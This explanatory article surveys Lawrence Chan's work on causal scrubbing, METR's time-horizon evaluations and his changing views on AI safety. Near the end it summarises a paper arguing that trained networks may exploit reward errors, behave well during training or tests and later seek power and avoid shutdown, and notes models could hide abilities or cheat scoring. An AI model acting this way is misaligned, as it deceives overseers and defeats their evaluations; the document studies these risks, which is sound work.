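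The team then found that the two counting heads also respond to whether the sequence starts with an opening bracket. The sequence ")(()", for instance, has equal numbers of each bracket but starts with a closing one. Adding this to the explanation raised the score to 93%. More detailed accounts of how the heads did their work scored lower:

| Explanation | Score |
|---|---|
| Two heads check the count and a third checks the nesting | 88% |
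| The two heads also check the first bracket | 93% |
| The same, plus how the two heads get their information | 88% |
| The 93% version, plus how the third head checks each position | 77% |
| The same, with a more accurate account of an earlier head's attention | 84% |
| All the details together | 72% |

A more detailed explanation allows more swaps, so it has more chances to fail. The last one combined activations from up to 51 different inputs in a single run.

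These scores look better than they are. Only 26% of the sequences were balanced, and a program that ignored the brackets and always gave a 26% chance of "balanced" would have a loss of 0.57. That is a score of 87% on the team's scale, so the most detailed explanation did worse than this constant guess. The team pointed this out in a comment on its results and wrote that it should probably have included the comparison from the start. It still considered the explanation meaningful, because the original network is very confident and the scrubbed network would probably beat the constant guess if its confidence were rescaled. That is plausible, but it means that 72% cannot be read as the share of the network that the team understood.

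### Induction heads

The second case concerned a better-known explanation. If a text contains "Mr. Dursley" and later "Mrs. Durs", a language model can predict "ley" by finding the earlier "urs" and copying what came next. Researchers at Anthropic had attributed this ability to induction heads. In the standard account, a head in the first layer records at each position the preceding token, or piece of text. At the second "urs", an induction head in the next layer looks for a position where the recorded token is "urs", finds the first "ley" and copies it.

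*Causal Scrubbing Results on Induction Heads* tests this account on a two-layer, attention-only language model with eight heads per layer. The team selected text ending in tokens after which induction is often useful. The model's loss on this text was 0.160, and resampling the outputs of its two induction heads raised it to 0.213. The scores measure how much of this 0.053 gap an explanation recovers.

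The standard account recovered only 35%. When the team tested its parts separately, the claim about what the head copies scored 90%, and the claim about the record it searches scored 79%. The claim that the search depends only on the current token, with no contribution from the first layer, scored lowest, at 51%.

The team improved the account in stages:

| Change to the explanation | Score |
|---|---|
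| Standard account | 35% |
| All first-layer heads contribute, through their average attention to the current or previous token | 62% |
| The search also uses the last three tokens, not just one | 76% |
| Four first-layer heads work without any scrubbing | 91% |
| Instead, three of those heads act as if they attended only to the current token | 86% |

The fourth version scored highest mainly because it contained fewer claims. Several first-layer heads attend to every copy of the current token in the text, so replacing their attention with an average damaged them. Leaving those heads unchanged avoided the damage but didn't explain it. The final version scored five points lower but included the specific claim that attending to several copies of the same token has nearly the same effect as attending to the current one.

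The first result is more important because induction heads were among the best-supported findings in the field, yet the simple explanation of them accounted for about a third of their effect in this model. That explanation was plausible and had several kinds of evidence behind it, but these had not revealed how much it left out. Larger models may differ.

### Wrong explanations that pass

A high score does not prove that an explanation is right, though a low score is good evidence that something is missing. In *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing*, Scheurer, Lindner and colleagues (2023) tested the method on small artificial programs whose workings they knew exactly. It often did well. For a program that added four digits in a particular order, they tested all 24 orderings of the digits in the explanation, and explanations with more mistakes had higher losses.

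It failed when errors cancelled out. In one example, a program adds up a list of numbers whose last entry is either 1 or −1, and then wrongly adds 2. Its error is always 2. A false explanation holds that the last entry doesn't matter, so causal scrubbing replaces that entry at random:

| Last entry | Replacement | Error after scrubbing | Share of cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 25% |
| −1 | −1 | 2 | 25% |
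| 1 | −1 | 0 | 25% |
| −1 | 1 | 4 | 25% |

The average error is still 2, so the false explanation scores 100%. Comparing the errors on each input separately would show that it is false. Redwood's team had chosen averages because it did not want an explanation to have to account for random noise that doesn't affect overall performance. Scheurer and his co-authors recommended looking at individual inputs as well, and noted that cancellation is most likely when the network performs badly.

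Scrubbing can even make a network look better than it is. Suppose a network is asked for a bit it cannot compute. In easy rounds a right guess earns 2 points and a wrong one loses 1, so it guesses. In hard rounds a right guess earns 10 and a wrong one loses 20, so it answers "I don't know" and gets 0. A false explanation of this network is that it gives the correct answer in hard rounds. Causal scrubbing may then replace a hard round with any round that has the same output under the explanation. Half the time it picks an easy round in which the network guessed the hard round's correct bit, so the average score in hard rounds rises from 0 to 5 because the explanation supplied the correct answer.

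Similarly, in the brackets experiment, the score rose from 77% to 84% when the team split one head's input into more parts and sampled them separately. The team concluded that the gain was spurious, because mixing the parts had only diluted a signal that the explanation had missed.

In a comment on *Practical Pitfalls*, a member of the Redwood team replied that causal scrubbing is best understood as calculating a strong prediction from an explanation. False explanations can make true predictions, so passing the test proves little, but failing it still counts against the explanation. To address this, the team proposed an adversary who adds whatever details would change the score most. In the hard-and-easy game, for example, the adversary could require that hard rounds be swapped only with hard rounds, which would remove the advantage. But the team did not know how to combine two explanations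 that divide the network in incompatible ways, so it never had a complete version of this test.

A vague explanation can also pass the test without being informative. Jenner, Garriga-Alonso and Zverev (2023), in *A Comparison of Causal Scrubbing, Causal Abstractions, and Related Methods*, point out that if an explanation treats every component and all of its information as important, causal scrubbing cannot swap anything and the score is 100%. For the same reason, the explanation "this part sorts the list" passes whatever sorting method the part uses. Redwood answered that the test measures accuracy and that researchers should separately prefer more specific explanations. This works when somebody compares explanations by hand, as in the induction study. But accepting vague explanations is a serious weakness if a computer searches for the highest-scoring one, and the team had no settled way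 to reward detail.

Buck Shlegeris, a co-author, later reviewed *Causal Scrubbing* and still considered its score the most reasonable one available. He thought its main contribution was negative, in that it showed how poor existing explanations were and helped persuade Redwood to give up interpretability research a few months later. In his view, nobody had produced a very faithful explanation of any network beyond toy examples. He suggested that few others adopted the method because it was a nuisance to implement and made their explanations look bad. Another commenter replied that it had seen some use on tiny models, and that published explanations of how networks do modular arithmetic had held up well.

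### From swaps to proofs

Causal scrubbing was closely related to causal abstraction, which Atticus Geiger and colleagues had been applying to neural networks since 2020. Redwood's team knew this work but forgot to cite it in the original post. Geiger's method makes the same change to the network and to the explanation, then checks whether their outputs still match. In the three-number example, it could replace a first number of 5 with 1 and check that both respond in the same way. Causal scrubbing makes only changes that should have no effect if the explanation is correct.

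Jenner and colleagues found that each method accepts some explanations that the other rejects. Geiger's method, for instance, rejects the explanation in which everything matters, while causal scrubbing can detect other mistakes because it can mix activations from more inputs at once. This mixing can make the computation grow exponentially with the size of the explanation. In *Causal Abstraction*, Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025) developed a general theory that includes causal scrubbing and several other ways of intervening on a network. The theory gives researchers a common language for their tests, but they still have to decide which changes to use when testing an explanation.

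Chan returned to the problem in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), with Jason Gross, Rajashree Agrawal and others. They studied small transformers trained to output the largest of several numbers, and used explanations of how these networks worked to prove that their accuracy was at least a certain value. One can prove a network's exact accuracy without understanding it by running it on every possible input, but this takes an enormous amount of computation as the inputs get longer. If one knows how the network finds the largest number, one can treat many inputs together and write a much shorter proof.

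This approach deals with both main weaknesses of causal scrubbing. A wrong explanation cannot produce a false guarantee, because the proof would fail, and an explanation in which everything matters saves no computation. The team tried 102 proof strategies on 151 trained networks. Shorter proofs seemed to require more understanding, and more faithful explanations gave stronger guarantees. The main obstacle was noise, the many small errors in a network's weights that have no apparent pattern. A short proof has to allow for all of them adding up in the worst way. Even on this simple task, the guarantees became weaker as the proofs became shorter, and the paper does not show how to extend the method to large language models.

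Most researchers still test explanations by intervening on networks. The survey *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (2024) found that most interpretability studies continued to use ad hoc evaluations. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (2024) turned some common claims about circuits, the parts of a network said to perform a task, into statistical tests. One tests minimality, the claim that a circuit contains nothing unnecessary. A published circuit for completing code documentation passed, but in two others the researchers could remove 20% of the connections with little effect on how well the circuit matched the full model.

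Shared benchmarks have since made it easier to compare methods. In *MIB: A Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark* (2025), Aaron Mueller, Geiger and colleagues tested methods on four tasks and five language models. Some methods are designed to find the components that matter for a task, and others to find where a model stores a particular piece of information. Among methods of the second kind, one that learned from labelled examples did best. Sparse autoencoders, a popular tool for breaking activations into interpretable features, did no better than the model's raw neurons.

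## Measuring AI capabilities at METR, and Chan's changed views, 2023–2026

In January 2023 Chan joined ARC Evals, a group at the Alignment Research Center, a Berkeley nonprofit. The group wanted to know whether a language model with tools and a computer could act on its own in dangerous ways, for example by acquiring money, copying itself to new machines and getting past obstacles. In *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (2023), Megan Kinniment, Chan and colleagues built four simple agents, programs that let a language model take actions on a computer, and gave them twelve tasks related to these abilities. The agents completed only the easiest ones.

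ARC Evals later became an independent nonprofit and renamed itself METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research). It had run early tests on GPT-4 and Claude, but in *Clarifying METR's auditing role* the organisation describes these as informal pilots, not audits. Its priority was to develop evaluation methods that governments, companies and other testers could use.

Chan left METR in the autumn of 2023 to work on interpretability, including *Compact Proofs*, and returned in August 2024. In a later review of his career plans, he called leaving a mistake in hindsight. He thought his interpretability ideas had not been very good, and that he had underrated METR's resources and how much he could do there.

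### Measuring difficulty in human time

It is hard to infer from a benchmark score of 90% what work an AI model could do, and models often reach the top of a benchmark so quickly that it cannot track progress for long. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) proposed measuring models by the length of the tasks they can complete, where length is the time a skilled human needs. Chan is the last of the paper's 25 authors.

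The team assembled about 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. These are some examples:

| Task | Time for a skilled person |
|---|---|
| Pick out the shell script from four file names | 3 seconds |
| Look up a simple fact on Wikipedia | 1 minute |
| Fix a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation | 9 minutes |
| Work out a data conversion from examples and write a program for it | 56 minutes |
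| Make a program that tests trading strategies 30 times faster | 8 hours |

To get these times, METR recorded more than 800 attempts by skilled people, totaling 2,529 hours. For most tasks, the length is the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts, so a task that took one person one hour and another four hours counts as a two-hour task. The team had to estimate the length of 21 tasks itself.

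It then ran 13 AI models on the tasks, about eight times each, and fitted a curve to each model's results:

probability of success = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

Here t is the length of the task, h is the model's time horizon and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the probability is 50%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in the study, had a time horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% success rate on tasks of about 15 minutes. Those two figures imply a β of about 1, which gives the following predictions:

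| Task length | Calculation | Predicted success |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 1 / (1 + 15/59) | 80% |
| 59 minutes | 1 / (1 + 59/59) | 50% |
| 4 hours | 1 / (1 + 240/59) | 20% |
| 8 hours | 1 / (1 + 480/59) | 11% |

These are averages over tasks that vary a lot in difficulty for a model. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, which had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at about a third and had mixed results on the rest.

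A time horizon measures tasks by how long they take people, not by how long a model can work without help. When models can finish a task, they usually do so several times faster than people. METR counts a thousand separate one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, not as a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could each do one. In a typical long task, such as debugging a complex system, each step depends on what the earlier ones revealed.

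From 2019 to early 2025, the horizon of the best models doubled about every 212 days, or seven months. Kwa and colleagues calculated that at this rate it would pass one working month, or 167 hours, between late 2028 and early 2031. They also noticed that the horizon doubled faster among models released in 2024, about every three months, but they had too little data to tell whether this would last.

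To find out what had improved, contractors read records of the models' attempts, and the team sorted a sample of failures by cause. GPT-4 had repeated a failed action in 12 of 31 failures, while OpenAI's later model o1 did so in only 2 of 32. Half of o1's failures came from giving up or submitting an answer too early, though o1 was failing at harder tasks than GPT-4 was.

### Longer horizons in 2026

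By early 2026 the test was nearly too easy to measure the best models. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, had predicted in January that the longest horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. Cotra (2026) wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours within weeks. But the 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, because the test contained few very long tasks and METR had often guessed how long those would take a person. In May, METR warned that any measurement above 16 hours was unreliable.

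METR therefore added longer and more open-ended tasks. The results appeared in November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which reported that the abilities that matter for AI research and development were improving fast and becoming harder to measure. Chan is not among the contributors.

Some abilities were still improving exponentially, but models did worse on tasks that required judgement than on coding. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of an article in MIT Technology Review, describes two of the judgement tasks. In one, models designed new evaluations of AI systems, but METR's staff considered none of the evaluations useful. In the other, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

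### Does the trend apply to real work?

The main objection to the measure is that real work is much less tidy than METR's tasks. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), Naam compared time horizons with data that OpenAI and Google had published about their own use of AI. He found that, at an 80% success rate, METR's trend implied a horizon 33 times as long as the one in OpenAI's data and 41 times as long as the one in Google's. He converted his METR figures from a broader index of AI capabilities, so part of the gap may come from the conversion.

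METR agrees that a model with an eight-hour horizon could not do every eight-hour job. The people it timed were new to each task, and someone who knew the project would often be much faster. On some problems from METR's own software, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained it. Most jobs also involve working with other people and pursuing goals that no program can score. METR expects horizons for different kinds of valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude, so a 33-fold gap is compatible with its account.

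Forecasts depend more on whether horizons on real work grow at the same rate as those on METR's tasks. If they do, real work would lag METR's tasks by about three years, because a 33-fold gap is about five doublings and each takes seven months at the long-run rate. Kwa and colleagues tested this by giving each of their longer tasks one point for each of 16 "messy" features, such as a novel situation or a limited resource. Each point lowered the success rate by about 8 percentage points. But on tasks of under an hour, the success rate had risen by about 40 percentage points since January 2023 in both the messier and the tidier half.

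This is some evidence that messiness lowers performance without slowing progress. However, the average task scored only 3.2 out of 16 for messiness and none scored above 8, while the team put writing a good research paper at 9 to 15. Naam also reports that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly than METR's trend between June and October 2026. That is a short period at a single company, but if the slower growth continues, METR's trend will be a poor guide to when AI can do such work.

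Other critics question the measurement itself. *How to game the METR plot* pointed out that only 14 tasks were of the lengths that decided the best models' scores at the time, so one or two extra successes could noticeably raise a horizon. Most were cybersecurity or machine-learning tasks, which AI companies train their models to do anyway. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that tasks of 2 minutes were nearly as hard for AI as tasks of 30 minutes. Raising a horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Since the best models passed this range some time ago, the finding casts more doubt on the earlier trend than on the recent one.

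The growth rate seems more reliable than any single horizon. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), ErnestScribbler reanalysed the data, allowing for uncertainty in the human times. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. Counting people's failed attempts, which METR leaves out, raised the horizons by 28–47%. A consistent error in the human times could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. ErnestScribbler could not rule out that METR had given harder tasks to more skilled people, which would also distort the growth rate.

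### Chan's views in 2018 and 2024

When Chan began his doctorate, he thought tests like METR's would be basically useless for human-level AI. In March 2024, between his two periods at METR, he listed this among many views he had changed, in *How my views on AI(S) have changed over the last 5.5 years* ("AI(S)" means AI and AI safety).

| Subject | Autumn 2018 | March 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Progress in AI | Needs many key insights | Needs fewer insights |
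| Human-level AI | Median estimate of 2050–2060 | Probably by 2035 |
| Speed of the transition | Sudden | Somewhat gradual, with useful systems along the way |
| Academic theory of machine learning | A decent chance of helping alignment | Little use so far, and unlikely to help in time |
| Understanding networks' inner workings | Probably impossible in time | Uncertain |
| Testing what AI systems do | Basically useless for human-level AI | Tests for dangerous capabilities can help governance |
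| Preventing a catastrophe | A matter of solving technical alignment | Requires governance as well |

Two OpenAI systems changed Chan's mind about scale. In 2018 he expected advanced AI to search explicitly through possible plans, as DeepMind's Go programs did. OpenAI Five, which played the video game Dota 2, made him less sure because it used large recurrent networks and no especially clever techniques. In 2019 the language model GPT-2 convinced him that simply training larger networks on more data could keep improving their abilities.

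He also became more optimistic about avoiding catastrophe, partly because many more people were working on the problem and partly because he thought governance might slow AI development. He gave more weight than before to people misusing AI, since a gradual transition would leave more time for it. He now expected most workable safety plans to rely on AI systems to do much of the alignment research.

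One commenter replied that these changes closely matched those of the average person in the Bay Area who worries about AI risk, and Chan agreed that this was at least roughly right. His changes of mind are therefore weak as independent evidence, because he and his colleagues were responding to the same events and to one another.

### Why he gave up on ambitious value learning

Chan judged his own early research most harshly. In 2018 he considered inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) for ambitious value learning one of the most important problems to work on. The aim was to infer human values so completely that a powerful AI could safely act on them without further supervision. By 2024 he thought that "most of my work on this topic was basically useless".

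He gave little argument for this verdict, but other parts of the list suggest reasons. He no longer expected anyone to solve alignment well enough to put such a powerful, independent AI in charge, at least without help from AI. Without that prospect, a complete account of human values loses its main use.

He also thought he had misjudged where reward inference would go wrong. Like many academics, he had assumed the danger was that a machine would be too simple to understand what people wanted. He had thought little about ontology identification (finding which parts of an AI's internal model correspond to the things people care about) or about what happens when people cannot see everything an AI does. Suppose a cleaning robot hides the rubbish in a cupboard and its owner, seeing a clean floor, rewards it. A perfect model of the owner's biases would not fix this, because the owner's mistake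 comes from missing information.

Chan reached this verdict before *AssistanceZero* showed in 2025 that assistance games could work in a complex setting, so the result could not have influenced him. His 2026 complaint that nobody had built on the assistive bandit is a separate point, since research can be useful even if nobody builds on it.

*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, which Chan wrote with Richard Ngo and Sören Mindermann and published at the ICLR conference in 2024, argues that even if researchers found the right reward function, a network trained on it might learn to pursue something else. Chan did not mention this argument in his list.

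The paper's argument has three steps. First, people make mistakes when they reward a network's behaviour, and a network that understands how its training works can exploit the mistakes they are unlikely to notice. Second, the network may learn a goal that was only correlated with reward during training. For example, a research assistant rewarded only for results that were both true and impressive might learn to aim for impressive results, and the difference would show only when a result was impressive but false. Third, money, computing power and freedom from being shut down are useful for almost any large-scale goal, so a network with such a goal would have a reason to behave well during training and seek power later.

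Ngo, Chan and Mindermann supported parts of this argument with experiments on existing systems, but the argument remains a prediction about more capable ones. It depends heavily on the second step, because a network that learned only narrow habits, or goals confined to the task at hand, would have little reason to seek power. Chan's list gives another reason for doubt, since he had come to think that simple, unprincipled safety methods might keep working on powerful AI.

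The argument also bears on METR's tests. A network that recognises a test could behave well only during the test, so good behaviour there is weak evidence of good intentions. Capability tests partly avoid this problem because a model cannot fake an ability it lacks. It could still hide an ability or cheat the scoring program, and METR's staff check suspicious runs for cheating before they publish a time horizon.

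### Theory and experiments

Chan had criticised theory before his 2024 list. In March 2023, he, Leon Lang and Erik Jenner published *Natural Abstractions: Key Claims, Theorems, and Critiques*, a long post examining John Wentworth's hypothesis that the structure of the world leads very different minds to learn roughly the same concepts. If the hypothesis is true, ontology identification should be easier, because an AI's concepts would resemble ours.

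Wentworth's telephone theorem is about information that passes through a long chain of steps. In the limit, only information that every step preserves perfectly survives. For instance, if each step has a 1% chance of flipping a yes-or-no message, the message is right only 57% of the time after 100 steps, barely better than a guess. Wentworth proposed that our concepts summarise the facts that survive over long distances, such as the temperature of a gas rather than the position of each molecule.

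Chan, Lang and Jenner stated the claims more precisely and wrote out proofs. They concluded that the theorems did not prove the most important claim, that different minds learn the same concepts, because a theorem about which information survives does not show what a mind will learn from it. They also criticised the work for imprecise definitions, few experiments and little use of earlier research, though these objections do not settle whether the hypothesis is true.

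*Touch reality as soon as possible*, which Chan wrote about a month after ChatGPT's release, gives more general advice. He had met many newcomers who planned ambitious projects by combining several ideas from recent papers. He warned that published claims in machine learning are often wrong or hard to reproduce, and that methods that work may not work for the reasons people think. If a project relies on four claims and each has an 80% chance of holding up, the chance that all four hold is only 41%. A quick experiment on the most doubtful claim can save months of work.

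Chan reviewed this advice in December 2024 and still agreed with it, but he no longer thought it worth recommending because most of the field had already turned to experiments. He would have added that small, concrete results help researchers stay motivated. In his 2024 list he still thought machine-learning researchers undervalued conceptual work, though he now had in mind cheap experiments and proof sketches more than difficult theorems.

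Chan's main complaint about academic theory was that its bounds were "pretty vacuous". A bound is a guarantee about how often a network will be wrong on new data, and it is vacuous if it guarantees only an error rate below, say, 130%. He traced this problem to a 2016 paper by Zhang and colleagues, *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, in 2026 posts on LessWrong, where he writes as LawrenceC. They found that standard image networks could memorise completely random labels. With ten categories, such a network would score 100% on its training images and about 10% on new ones. A guarantee that depends only on network size and the amount of data has to cover this case too, so it cannot explain why the same network does well when the labels are real.

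Chan wrote that the paper had arguably killed classical deep learning theory, then called this a bit of an exaggeration. In another post, he reviewed the paper *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*. He welcomed it but doubted the stronger versions of its claim. His view of theory therefore seems to have changed little since 2024.

In November 2026 his LessWrong profile listed Cal OES, the California Governor's Office of Emergency Services, as his current employer and METR among his previous ones. It does not describe his role at Cal OES or give a start date.
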